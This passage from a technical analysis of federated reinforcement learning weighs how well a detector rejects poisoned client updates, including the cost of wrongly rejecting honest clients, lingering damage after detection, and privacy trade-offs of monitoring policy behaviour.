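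### The cost for 20 honest clients

The accumulator wrongly rejected 22.7 to 31.8 per cent of honest updates. With 20 honest and ten bad clients, an average round looks like this:

| | Honest updates | Bad updates |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 20 | 10 |
| Rejected | 4.5 to 6.4 | 9.75 to 9.85 |
| Accepted | 13.6 to 15.5 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Over all of training, the server rejects about 1,200 to 1,700 honest updates. The accepted honest clients would each have to collect 29 to 47 per cent more episodes to make up for the lost experience. At least three in ten rejected updates are honest, so rejection alone is poor grounds for accusing a client.

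The ratio of honest to bad updates rejected gets worse when attackers are rarer. If only one of the 30 clients were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the server would reject seven to nine honest updates for every bad one. It would also reject honest updates when nobody attacked. In training without attacks, the accumulator reduced the return to 0.886 of normal, a loss of about 26 points on LunarLander.

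The rates don't show how the errors are distributed among clients. Each honest client might lose a quarter of its updates, or the server might exclude five honest clients almost permanently. The second outcome is plausible for a method that accumulates evidence, and it would do more harm if those five clients worked in unusual environments. Each LunarLander run used a single setting of the environment's dynamics, so noise probably caused most of these errors. Real differences between clients would probably cause more.

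### Why harm can remain after detection

The attack still caused a loss of 82 points in one run, which is odd if the server rejected about 98 per cent of bad updates. Even if all the missed updates came at the start, they would amount to only four to seven rounds of unfiltered attack. Some of the loss may come from the detector itself, which reduces the return even without attackers. Chance may explain more of it, since the results for random interference differ widely. The detection rate might also include updates that the server flagged only after using them.

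Late detection matters because removing an attacker doesn't undo what its updates have done to the policy. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) makes this point about supervised learning. Its detector monitors clients over a sliding window of rounds and excludes those it finds malicious. Recovery is undermined if the honest clients continue training from a compromised model, so ideally they would retrain from scratch without the attackers.

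Retraining takes more work in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. A hospital can reuse its labelled scans, but a robot has to collect new episodes, because its past ones came from a policy that the attackers had influenced. The server could instead return to a saved policy, as Wan and colleagues do after hardware faults, but it would have to know when the attack began, and it would have no clean copy to restore if the attackers were present from the first round.

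### Monitoring behaviour as well as updates

Zheng and Chen conclude that servers should monitor the policy's behaviour as well as clients' updates. They propose, but have not yet tested, checks for interference that recurs in particular states, changes in what the policy does when it returns to the same state, and shifts in which states it visits from round to round. These checks make sense for an attack like theirs, whose effects are spread thinly across a gradient but concentrated in a few decisions.

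The server would need to know which states the clients visit and which actions they take there, but in a federation of hospitals, those states are the patient records that federated training is supposed to keep private. A malicious client could also send invented episodes that show nothing unusual.

Sharing separate gradients already carries some of this risk. In *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, He and Anle (2025) reconstructed clients' private experience from shared gradients in control and driving tasks. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the gradient from each step to recover a simulated robot's actions almost perfectly and its camera views approximately. Averaging gradients over many steps may reveal less, while sending the episodes themselves would reveal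 all of the clients' experience in them.

Checks that use summaries are less intrusive. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks only the loss that each client reports from round to round. In its test, the malicious client was detectable because it manipulated those reports. A client that reported its loss truthfully and poisoned only its updates might go undetected.

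A server with its own simulator, which FedPG-BR already needs, could monitor some behaviour without asking clients for more data. It could keep a fixed set of simulated states and calculate how each client's update, applied alone, would change the policy's choices in them. A client might then stand out if, round after round, it pushed towards the same action in states where the policy had no clear preference, and it couldn't hide this by sending a false report. But noise would affect these calculations too, and an honest client in an unusual environment would also push steadily towards the actions that work best there. The test would also miss interference in kinds of states missing from the server's set.
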